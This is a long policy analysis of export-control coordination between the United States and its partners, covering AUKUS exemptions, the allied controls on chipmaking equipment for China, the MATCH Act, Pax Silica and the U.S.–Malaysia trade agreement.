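Companies still apply for licences that they may not need. Over three months, the State Department compared licence requests for the two countries with the list of excluded items and found that only about 18% were for items on it. Some of the others probably involved a buyer who was not an Authorized User or a sale above the value limit. Habit seems to explain part of it too. Senior American and Australian officials exchanged letters on the subject in February 2026, and the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment* (2026), a joint factsheet with the Pentagon, tells firms to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications". The State Department took an average of 16.6 days to process requests for excluded items, so a company that applies out of caution no longer loses much time.

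Australian permit data also suggest that some trade has moved to the exemption. North America's share of the permits Australia issued fell from 28% in the 2023–24 financial year to 14% in 2025–26, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls Summary Report* (2026). But a share can fall because permits for other regions rise, and North America's was back up to 20% in the last quarter. Australia still issued 213 permits for military goods and technology with American end users in 2025–26. The figures exclude licence-free transfers, so they do not measure how much trade has moved.

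There is less evidence on how well Australia enforces its new law. In the last quarter of 2025–26, Australia issued 689 permits and recorded no denials or prohibition notices. It may have recorded no denials because companies withdrew doubtful applications or did not submit them, and the figures do not cover undeclared exports.

The State Department now plans a more limited version for other allies. According to The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026), a senior official said in December 2026 that general licences, which approve categories of less sensitive items in advance, would begin in earnest the following month. The official also said that Washington and Seoul were working to link their control systems.

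### South Korea and the controls on Russia

BIS can use the same exchange to build a coalition quickly. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to many more goods bound for Russia. It exempted countries that had adopted substantially similar controls or had said they intended to. The first list had 32 countries: the 27 members of the European Union, plus Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand.

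South Korea had hesitated to impose its own controls and was not on the list. A South Korean company that made electronics with American equipment might therefore need the U.S. government's permission to sell them in Russia, while a Japanese competitor dealt only with its own government. Within days the South Korean government announced tighter controls and sent its trade minister to Washington, and in early March BIS agreed to exempt South Korea. South Korean controls on 57 more types of goods took effect on 26 March.

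BIS accepted South Korea's promise about three weeks before the country had fully carried it out, whereas Australia had to pass its law before the president would certify it. The threat of American licensing probably made Seoul act faster, although pressure to join the wider sanctions was also growing that week. Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland joined the list in April 2022, and Taiwan's later addition brought the total to 38.

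The exempt countries did not enforce their controls equally well. EU members share one sanctions law but prosecute violations separately, and their penalties differed so much that the EU adopted a directive in April 2024 to set common minimum standards. Some governments did bring cases, and in 2023 a Dutch court sentenced a businessman to 18 months in prison for exporting computer chips and other electronics to Russia. Even so, Russia continued to obtain chips designed by companies in coalition countries, largely through resellers in mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. None of those places was part of the coalition, so an exemption for countries with similar controls gave BIS no leverage over them.

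### New controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement

Because Russia can block additions to the Wassenaar list, the United States and some of its allies have begun to adopt the same controls separately. In September 2024 a BIS rule required licences for quantum computers, certain chipmaking tools, machines that print metal parts and technology for an advanced type of transistor. The rule also created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which lets exporters send these items without a licence to countries with equivalent national controls, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

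BIS judges each country item by item. Its table of eligible countries, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), shows how the list for metal-printing machines grew:

| Country | Eligible from |
|---|---|
| Italy, United Kingdom | 6 September 2024 |
| Finland | 17 September 2024 |
| Norway | 1 November 2024 |
| Netherlands | 2 December 2024 |

A Dutch buyer therefore had to wait three months longer than an Italian one to use the same exception. Unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, the exception gives governments a reason to match U.S. controls, and no country can veto another's. But a country that neither makes nor buys much of this equipment has little to gain from copying the rules. The exception was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (*15 CFR Part 740*) in August 2026.

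### The equipment rule of December 2024

BIS's December 2024 rule on foreign-made chipmaking machines bound for China waived the licence requirement for machines shipped from 33 listed countries. The list included Japan and the Netherlands, which had already controlled exports of some of their own equipment, and most of the EU. It did not include South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

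The exemption depends on where the machine is shipped from. The Dutch government decides whether a covered machine can go from the Netherlands to China, but the same machine shipped from a factory in Malaysia also needs a licence from BIS. A finding of comparability can also be narrow: BIS had accepted South Korea's controls on Russia, but South Korea is not on the list of countries exempted for equipment going to China. Being on the list does not prove that a country controls everything the United States does. Many of the listed European countries make little or no advanced chipmaking equipment, so their controls have hardly been tested.

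Some BIS exemptions depend more on the risk of diversion than on a partner's law. In 2011 BIS created the Strategic Trade Authorization, which lets 36 low-risk destinations receive many sensitive items without individual licences, according to GAO's *Country-Based Export License Exemptions*. The July 2026 rule that eased chip exports to the United Arab Emirates also moved the country into BIS's favoured group, even though it belongs to none of the four multilateral control regimes. To compensate, the U.S. government vets specific recipients in the Emirates instead of trusting the country as a whole, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*.

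### The cost of working with everyone else

A country that matches U.S. law also adopts U.S. restrictions on dealings with third countries. Under Australia's 2024 amendments, for example, a researcher in Melbourne might need a permit to share controlled technology with a Chinese colleague in the same laboratory, which had not previously counted as an export. While the bill was being prepared, the Australian Academy of Science warned that it would make work with Britain and the United States easier and work with other countries harder. The government responded by exempting fundamental research and many transfers to citizens and permanent residents of 25 other countries, not including China. These exemptions probably protect most university science, since much of it is intended for publication and never involved controlled technology. They help less with applied projects funded by companies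 or defence ministries.

Canadian firms have made a similar complaint about the register through which they regained their exemption. The industry association CADSI called the Controlled Goods Program "unnecessarily constraining" and said it covered outdated technology. In an exchange of letters published by the Government of Canada, the Canadian and American governments praised the program for reducing the risk of diversion and allowing closer defence cooperation. Both views can be right, since the costs fall on every registered company, including those that sell nothing to the United States.

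Defence companies in Britain and Australia object most to still needing U.S. approval for reexports. If an Adelaide firm makes a part from technical data received under the AUKUS exemption, it needs U.S. authorisation to sell the part to Japan. One company asked the State Department for an open licence to cover sales to NATO members and other close allies. According to the Federal Register, the department refused because the expedited procedures were meant to help trade among the three countries, not reexports from them. After several companies complained that the original exemption did not apply outside the three countries, the department did create a separate one for equipment that contractors take abroad to support the three countries' armed forces.

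## Coordinating without a treaty: chipmaking equipment and Pax Silica

On 27 January 2023, officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in Washington to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China. Each government then wrote its own rules under its own law, with no joint committee like CoCom to decide on individual sales. Because the terms of the understanding are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a gap in the Dutch or Japanese rules violated it or was allowed by it.

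The United States had acted first, with rules in October 2022 that stopped Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest American makers of chipmaking machines, from equipping China's most advanced plants without a licence. But Chinese plants could replace many of those machines with Japanese ones, and they already bought their best lithography machines from the Netherlands. A U.S. official acknowledged to Reuters that the American controls would lose their effect over time if other countries did not join, according to CSIS.

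### Why the older lithography machines matter

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019, when it did not renew ASML's licence to ship one. The talks in 2023 were mostly about the previous generation, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Some DUV machines, called immersion machines, pass the light through a film of water to print finer lines. Only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make immersion machines.

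A chipmaker can get even finer lines by exposing the same layer several times, but this slows production and makes more of the chips faulty. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC probably used this method to make the 7-nanometre processor in a phone that Huawei released in August 2023. A country that can still buy and maintain older machines can therefore make fairly advanced chips despite a ban on the newest ones.

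Japan also matters for the steps before and after printing. Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that coat silicon wafers with light-sensitive film and develop the film after exposure. It also competes with the American companies in etching and deposition (adding thin layers of material).

### What the two governments controlled

| | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 8 March 2023 | 31 March 2023 |
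| In force | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
| Equipment | ASML's newer immersion machines (the NXT:2000i and later), some deposition machines, and protective films for extreme ultraviolet lithography | 23 types of machine for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection |
| Destinations | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with simpler licensing for 42 countries and regions, not including China |

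Neither rule names China. The Japanese trade minister said Japan had no particular country in mind, and the Dutch government presented its rule as a general security measure. In practice, China was the only large customer likely to have trouble getting a licence. But because the rules apply to all countries, officials are free to approve a Chinese application, so how far Japan and the Netherlands matched U.S. policy depended on licensing decisions that outsiders seldom see.

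The two governments did not copy the American restrictions on services either. After October 2022, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, while its Dutch engineers could continue. Lithography machines need regular recalibration, spare parts and software updates, so a plant's output gradually falls if it loses its service contract. Dutch law covers some of this work because exporting controlled parts or technology requires a licence, but an engineer who repairs a machine in China without exporting either may not need one.

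### How the Dutch took over licensing of two older machines

A chip has dozens of layers, and a lithography machine has to line each one up with the layers beneath it. Engineers call the alignment error "overlay". The Dutch rule of 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less. That included ASML's NXT:2000i but not its older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which are slightly less accurate but still useful for making advanced chips.

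In October 2023 BIS claimed jurisdiction over immersion machines with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres if they were going to plants in China that made advanced chips. The usual threshold of a quarter of the machine's value did not apply, so any controlled American content was enough. But BIS would give up its claim if the exporting country put the machine on its own control list.

The Netherlands did this on 7 September 2024. From then on, ASML applied to the Dutch government instead of BIS for licences to ship the two models. ASML called this a technical change and kept its sales forecast for the year. The change probably made little difference to Chinese buyers at first, but it gave Dutch officials the decision on each sale. It also widened the licence requirement, because the Dutch rule applied to every destination outside the EU, while the BIS rule applied only to certain Chinese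 plants. In April 2025 the Netherlands added more measuring and inspection equipment to its list.

The case suggests that threatening to apply U.S. law can bring a partner's export control list closer to the American one. But the threat worked only on a narrow point, and the Dutch government gained control over its own exporter in return.

### What China bought before the rules took effect

Chinese companies had almost 11 months between the American rules and the Dutch ones, and ASML's sales to China grew quickly. ASML's annual reports give the company's own figures, and the industry association SEMI tracks spending on chipmaking equipment in China from all suppliers:

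| Year | ASML's sales to China | Share of ASML's total sales | All spending on chip equipment in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% | $28 billion |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% | $37 billion |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% | $50 billion |

China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. Tokyo Electron made almost half of its sales in China in the spring of 2024, well after the Japanese rules took effect.

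Some of this buying was surely stockpiling. The Dutch government let ASML ship some of the newly restricted machines until the end of 2023, and it revoked part of one licence shortly before then. But ASML said it was also catching up on older orders. For two years it had been able to deliver less than half of what Chinese customers wanted, and it had machines to spare only when customers elsewhere postponed their orders. Many of the machines were for plants making less advanced chips, which the three governments had chosen not to restrict. SEMI's totals also include machines made in China and machines bought by foreign-owned plants there. The figures show that the controls left a very large legal market open, but not how many of the machines ended up making advanced chips.

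### The MATCH Act

In 2024 the Biden administration reportedly warned the Dutch and Japanese governments that it might apply the foreign direct product rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron. The administration's equipment rule, issued that December, exempted shipments from both countries. Congress now thinks the grace period is over, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the House and the Senate. The bill would give allies a deadline to match U.S. controls and apply U.S. rules to those that missed it.

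The timetable in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced, starts on the day the bill becomes law:

| Deadline | What U.S. agencies must do |
|---|---|
| 60 days | List the machines and plants that the controls should cover |
| 90 days | Brief Congress on the negotiations, on possible incentives and on which allies have not acted |
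| 150 days | Tighten U.S. rules, then either certify that every allied supplier country has matched them or name those that have not |
| 180 days | Send the first annual report on the remaining gaps |
| 240 days | Make the same certification, if they have used a single waiver of up to 90 days |

Allies would have to control exports of the listed machines to any buyer in China and refuse licences to supply any goods or servicing to the listed plants. Under the bill, they could instead use other controls "having the same practical effect". Ricketts is one of the bill's sponsors, and according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), the listed plants would include every facility run by the Chinese chipmakers CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC.

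If an ally fell short, the agencies would have to claim jurisdiction over its machines directly, restrict the U.S.-controlled components inside them, or both. ASML makes the lasers for its DUV machines in San Diego, for example, so the U.S. government could block their export for use in machines bound for China. ASML and Tokyo Electron could in theory face fines or lose access to American technology if they kept servicing machines in violation of the rules, according to ChinaTalk.

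Under the current House text, the ban on servicing would go further still, because the agencies could avoid it only by certifying that every supplier country had complied. If Japan failed to comply, a U.S. servicing rule could therefore apply to Dutch engineers as well. The agencies could later lift the rules for items from a country that caught up, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the country had weakened its controls.

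The deadlines are tight by past standards. Japan's rules took effect 177 days after the January 2023 understanding and the Dutch rules after 217 days, so both countries would have needed the waiver under a 150-day deadline. To get the waiver, U.S. agencies would have to tell Congress that an ally was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones.

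The ban on supplying named plants may cause more legal trouble than the deadline, because EU law has no equivalent of the Entity List. The Dutch government could still refuse each licence application for a listed machine going to an SMIC plant. Stopping the sale of an ordinary, unlisted part to the same plant would be much harder. The House text covers almost anything made with American technology.

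Since April, an amendment has dropped the bill's countrywide ban on cryogenic etching machines, which carve deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill by 36 votes to 8, but PolicyRisk's *MATCH Act*, a page on a legislation-tracking site, still listed it as in committee in July 2026. The Senate referred its own version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, to its Banking Committee. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

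### Identical rules or separate judgements

The bill's supporters make both a security argument and a commercial one. Ricketts called the current system a "patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that China avoids by using front companies, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. Controls on individual plants can also be evaded, because a Chinese company can legally buy machines for an older plant and later move them to a more advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers want to cover whole companies and their affiliates for this reason. Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee that oversees export controls, said China was using American and allied equipment to modernise its military, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill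 to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, an announcement from Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office.

The commercial argument is that American companies lose sales to foreign competitors when U.S. rules are stricter. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together still earned about $19 billion in China in 2025, so they have a lot to lose. Matching rules abroad would remove their disadvantage, but so would looser U.S. rules, so this argument alone is little help in deciding how strict the rules should be.

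The Dutch government has always insisted on making its own assessment. In January 2023 its trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one for one. In her letter to parliament that March, she gave three aims: keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve the country's technological lead. Only the first is a traditional reason for export controls. A government that also wants to preserve ASML's lead has to consider how much of the company's research depends on sales to China, and whether a ban would push Chinese companies to develop their own machines sooner. The Dutch government raised a similar objection to the MATCH Act in June 2026, saying the bill could harm both the country's national security and the market position of important Dutch companies, according to Tom's Hardware's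 *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*.

American policy also changes. In January 2026 BIS eased its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and the MATCH Act would expire after five years. An ally that copied U.S. rules exactly would have to adopt each change or risk restricting its own companies after Washington had stopped restricting American ones.

The American case is strongest for machines that a buyer can easily move between plants, because a Dutch or Japanese official who approves a sale to a harmless plant cannot be sure the machine will stay there. It is weaker for whole categories of older equipment used mainly for ordinary chips, where the security benefit is smaller and the lost sales are larger. The MATCH Act's wording on practical effect leaves some room for both approaches, but U.S. agencies would decide how much.

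### Pax Silica

Governments can also coordinate through political declarations, which commit them to much less. On 12 December 2025, the United States and six partners signed a declaration to begin Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the U.S. under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed for the United States, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The group grew quickly:

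| Date | New signatories |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| February 2026 | India |
| March 2026 | Sweden |
| April 2026 | Finland, Philippines |
| May 2026 | Norway |
| June 2026 | European Union, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal |
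| July 2026 | Italy |

Counts of Pax Silica's members differ, partly because some include participants that have not signed. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, although in June Taiwan was attending meetings without having signed. Malaysia, which matters a good deal for chip smuggling, is not a member. Members can also join Chinese initiatives, as Singapore and Kazakhstan have done with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

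The *Pax Silica Declaration* is mostly about investment and trade. Its signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", build trusted data networks and give one another access to AI technology. They also object to unfair dumping and other non-market practices, a common complaint about China, which the text does not name. The closest it gets to export controls is one sentence supporting cooperation on "the enforcement of our respective policies" that guard sensitive technologies. The word "respective" means that Japan and the Emirates, for example, can each cooperate in enforcing its own rules without having to adopt American ones.

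This makes the declaration easy to sign. The Dutch trade minister signed it in June 2026, while his government was objecting to the MATCH Act. The Dutch government expected membership to bring greater economic security, more funding for AI and more jobs in high-tech industry (*The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). The Netherlands accepted no binding export restrictions and no duty to pay into the group, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*. The European Commission similarly described the EU's signature as a commitment to work with partners on AI and supply chains (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

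At the same summit, Helberg said several Latin American countries and Kazakhstan would sign that week (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). Most of them make little or no advanced chip technology. They may help with minerals or shipping, but a group this varied is unlikely to agree on a detailed list of controlled machines. Bean notes that critics find Pax Silica unfocused and centred on the United States, and question why it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

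### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten of the members signed a longer text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are the ten countries that had joined Pax Silica by February. Some headlines mention nine partners and others eight, but the list is the same. *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), for example, counts India separately from the other eight. The Netherlands and the EU, which had signed the original declaration in June, did not sign the new one that day.

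The main addition is a shared description of what the signatories want to protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which summarises the State Department's release, describes two categories:

- sensitive technologies, including goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could bring military or intelligence advantages, create economic leverage or threaten security
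- critical infrastructure, including ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that manage supply chains

The San Francisco text is much broader and less precise than an export control list. A Dutch licensing officer can check whether a machine's overlay is 1.5 nanometres or less, but the text provides no such test for deciding whether a particular machine may go to a particular buyer. Its definition also depends on what each country already forbids, because a transfer is illicit only if it breaks some law.

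The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect these technologies. But the declaration creates no trade prohibitions or treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). None of the commitments in the State Department's release requires a government to adopt U.S. controls, refuse a licence or admit American inspectors. The State Department nonetheless says the declaration gives the group "a common baseline and a path to act on it". *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, called the group an "exclusive small circle".

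The State Department plans to work through five proposed working groups. They would cover policies that favour innovation, the use of advanced AI in industry, supply chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and the security and resilience of the technology itself. The last group is the most likely place for talks on export controls. The declaration does not specify how governments will carry out its commitments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). For now the working groups are a plan for further talks, and each country would still have to impose any new controls under its own law.

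The hubs could raise harder legal questions than the rest. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency developing New Clark City, where a Pax Silica industrial zone is planned, said the Philippines had refused U.S. requests for the zone to operate under U.S. law and for American staff to have diplomatic immunity. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was to give investors legal certainty.

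A planned project in Panama comes closest to practical enforcement. In August the State Department invited bids for a cargo-checking system called the Silicon Highway, on which it proposed to spend up to $50 million. The system would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to compare cargo lists, customs declarations and shipping records, so that inspectors could concentrate on suspicious cargo. Panamanian law would still determine what officials could seize. Applications closed on 20 August, but as of 17 November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the award or that work had begun. It also found no record of how much money, if any, Congress had provided for a separate $250 million Pax Silica fund that the State Department announced in March.

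## Writing U.S. controls into trade agreements

Malaysia has not joined Pax Silica, but it has signed a much stricter agreement, the U.S.–Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed it in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia would align with all U.S. unilateral export controls, and the United States would limit its tariffs on Malaysian goods. Malaysia had not ratified the agreement when the U.S. Supreme Court struck down those tariffs four months later.

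Trump had imposed the tariffs in April 2025 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the president special powers in an emergency. Malaysia's rate was originally 24%, and the agreement set it at 19% for most goods and at zero for 1,711 product categories, which made up about 12% of Malaysia's exports to the United States, according to Stock, in *Malaysia and the United States*. By August 2026 the United States had concluded ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, according to CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a guide by an American technology industry association. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*, Congress had no role in these agreements, and their most novel feature is their emphasis on economic security.

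### Article 5.2, paragraph by paragraph

Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) contains Malaysia's promises on export controls. Under paragraph 1, Malaysia must "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", cooperate with the United States through the existing multilateral regimes, and ensure that no Malaysian company backfills or weakens U.S. controls. Malaysia must do this "through its domestic regulatory process", so Malaysian agencies would write and apply the rules.

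The duty to cooperate through multilateral regimes adds little, since Malaysia is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The duty to align with unilateral U.S. controls is much broader, because those controls include the embargo on Cuba as well as the limits on AI chips. But "align" is vaguer than "adopt", so Malaysia could argue that similar results are enough.

The duty on backfill requires Malaysia to "ensure" that its companies don't do it. Under a literal reading, Malaysia would break its promise if one company sold China a restricted machine, even if officials had tried to stop the sale. But in 2011 a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal interpreted a similar duty to "ensure" as a duty to take proper care, not to guarantee the outcome.

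The agreement also leaves "its companies" undefined. A Chinese cloud provider's subsidiary in Johor is a Malaysian company if the test is where it is registered, but perhaps not if the test is who owns it. The article doesn't mention remote access either. Renting chips to a restricted Chinese company might count as undermining U.S. controls, but Malaysia could reply that the clause is about trade in goods and technology.

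Paragraph 2 is weaker. Malaysia must cooperate, consistent with Malaysian law, "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with companies and people on the Entity List and two U.S. Treasury sanctions lists, but it doesn't have to ban any particular transaction. This is still a large political step, because Malaysia has traditionally recognised only United Nations sanctions. Paragraph 3 is weaker still, requiring Malaysia only to "explore" setting up a system to review foreign investment for security risks.

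Under paragraph 4, if the United States determines that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its export controls and investment reviews. Yin (2025), in *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, calls this a carrot that could lead to easier access to advanced AI chips. But Malaysia could not demand any benefit under the paragraph. Section 5(k), the Cold War law on neutral countries, was more generous on paper because it required the Commerce Department to reward a country that qualified. Malaysia has not benefited much so far, and in November 2026 BIS named it among five countries with a high risk of diversion.

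### Which version of the U.S. rules Malaysia would follow

Paragraph 1 does not specify whether "in force" means the U.S. controls on the day of signature or the controls as BIS later changes them. Since October 2025, BIS has loosened its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China and tightened its rules on remote access. If the duty covers only the controls of October 2025, Malaysia would have to be stricter than the United States about the H200 but could ignore the new rule on remote access. If the duty follows U.S. law as it changes, Malaysia would have to match both changes.

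Other articles support the fixed reading. When the negotiators wanted to cover later changes, they said so explicitly, and Article 5.2 contains no such wording. Article 2.7, by contrast, applies to commitments on services that Malaysia "has made or hereafter makes", and Article 2.12 to border measures that the United States "may adopt in the future".

However, the article is probably better read as following U.S. law as it changes. A fixed copy of the October 2025 rules would soon be out of date, and Malaysian companies could then legally sell what American companies could not, contrary to the article's purpose. Paragraph 2 also identifies the Entity List by its place in the U.S. regulations, without a date, although BIS often adds names to it. Under the fixed reading, the two governments would need a formal amendment for each new control, and amendments take effect 60 days after both have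 completed their legal procedures unless they agree on another date. But the changing reading is harder for Malaysia to accept, because BIS could add to Malaysia's duties without asking it.

### What Malaysian law would need

In Malaysia, the cabinet can ratify an international agreement without a vote in parliament. The agreement changes domestic law only if parliament legislates or a minister uses existing powers. Under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, the trade minister can already add goods and technology to the list of controlled items by order, and can name restricted or prohibited end users. Malaysia could therefore copy many U.S. controls on items, and perhaps parts of the Entity List, without a new statute.

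The Act mainly covers exports, transit, transhipment and brokering. U.S. rules also cover sales within a country and remote access, where no chip crosses the Malaysian border. Malaysia would probably need new legislation to match those rules.

### How the two governments could enforce or end the agreement

Article 5.1 applies alignment to imports. If the United States restricts a third country's goods or services on economic or national security grounds and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure with an equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one. Malaysia has to do this only "to address a shared economic or national security concern". The alignment duty in Article 5.2 has no such limit, so Malaysia could not refuse to follow U.S. chip controls merely because it was less worried about the Chinese military.

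The agreement has no court or arbitrator to settle disputes. Under Article 7.4, a government that believes the other has broken the agreement can act under its own law, after seeking consultations "when practicable". The United States could raise tariffs or tighten its licensing. Malaysia could also retaliate, but it has much less leverage. Article 7.4 also leaves each government free to add tariffs to counter unfair trade practices or protect its security, so Malaysia could lose its 19% tariff rate even if it kept every promise.

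Article 7.5 lets either government leave the agreement on 180 days' notice without giving a reason. Article 5.3 also lets the United States terminate it and bring back the tariff rate of April 2025 if Malaysia makes a new bilateral trade deal with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" and consultations fail. The agreement contains no equally specific penalty for letting chips through to China.

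### The argument over sovereignty

Many Malaysians objected to the agreement. Yin, writing for the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, argued that the United States was extending security alignment beyond its traditional allies to countries generally considered neutral. Yin doubted that the word "shared" in Article 5.1 would protect Malaysia, because its officials would have to persuade Washington that they did not share its concern, and Washington could respond by threatening to end the agreement.

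Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) defended the agreement in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, published in November 2025. MITI wrote that Article 5.2 "merely states" that the two countries will cooperate in controlling sensitive goods and technology. It added that Malaysian law would govern any implementation and that Malaysia would keep its power to decide. On Article 5.1, MITI wrote that Malaysia would act only on shared concerns, after discussions with the United States and on a timetable that allowed it to weigh costs and benefits. It also noted that Malaysia did not have to amend any law to sign the agreement.

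MITI is right that no U.S. rule would automatically become Malaysian law. But its summary of Article 5.2 omits the duty to align with all U.S. controls, which critics object to most. Its account of Article 5.1 also understates Malaysia's duty, which begins when the United States notifies it of a measure, not after a discussion. A country can also sign an agreement without changing its laws and later have to change them to carry it out.

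The disagreement depends largely on how to read the references to Malaysian law. Yin concludes that a similar reference in Article 5.1 governs how Malaysia carries out its duty, not whether it has one. If the necessary law does not exist, Malaysia can pass it. The same reasoning applies to the duty to align, which Malaysia must meet "through its domestic regulatory process", so the critics have the better reading of the text. MITI's reading could still matter more in practice, because Malaysian officials would choose which controls to copy first and how strictly to enforce them.

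Yin also raises a risk that MITI does not address. Malaysia has more than 70 international investment agreements, and foreign investors can use some of them to sue the government before private arbitrators. Yin is concerned that Malaysia could face such claims if it acts against unfair practices by foreign-owned companies, as Article 5.1 requires. The Chinese owner of a data centre that lost its supply of chips under Article 5.2 might also sue, although many investment treaties make exceptions for security.

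### The agreements with Cambodia, Indonesia and Taiwan

Cambodia signed its agreement on the same day as Malaysia. Indonesia and Taiwan signed theirs in February 2026, shortly before the Supreme Court ruled. The World Trade Institute's *Cambodia* and *Indonesia* (2026) contain the texts of those two countries' agreements, and the Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) describes Taiwan's commitments. Wester and Snedden, of the Asia Society, reviewed how the ruling affected each partner.

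| Partner and date of signature | Wording on export controls | Legal force if ratified | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 26 October 2025 | Align with "all" U.S. unilateral controls in force; ensure that companies do not backfill | Firm duty, which Malaysia carries out through its own regulations | Minister declared the agreement void in March 2026; tariff talks continued |
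| Cambodia, 26 October 2025 | Align with "relevant" U.S. controls case by case; ensure that companies do not backfill | Firm duty, but alignment begins only with a U.S. request | Government said it would go ahead with ratification |
| Indonesia, 19 February 2026 | Align with U.S. controls; ensure that companies do not backfill | Firm duty, which Indonesia carries out through its own regulations | Tariff exemptions for nearly 10% of its exports to the United States in doubt |
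| Taiwan, 12 February 2026 | Cooperate on export controls beyond Taiwan's existing rules | Binding, but more cooperative in tone | Kept tariff relief that rested on a different U.S. law |

Cambodia has more leeway than Malaysia because the United States must ask it to match each control. MITI attributes Cambodia's better terms to its status as a least developed country. But Cambodia's promise on listed companies is slightly firmer, because only Malaysia's promise is limited to cooperation consistent with domestic law.

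After Cambodia signed, the United States removed it from Country Group D:5, according to Geopolitechs' *Cambodia being removed from EAR Group D:5 and the Geopolitics in it*. Cambodian companies should therefore no longer face the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips that applies to companies based in D:5 countries. The timing suggests that the removal was a reward, but it may not have been for export controls in particular, because the agreement also covers defence trade and D:5 is an arms embargo list.

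Indonesia has more work to do, because it also promised to develop and enforce a modern export control system. Finding the officials to license and inspect shipments is harder than promising to align with U.S. controls. Clauses that begin "Indonesia shall" far outnumber those that bind the United States, according to the law firm DFDL's *US Indonesia Trade Deal*. Either country can leave the agreement on 30 days' notice, compared with 180 days in Malaysia's agreement and six months in Cambodia's.

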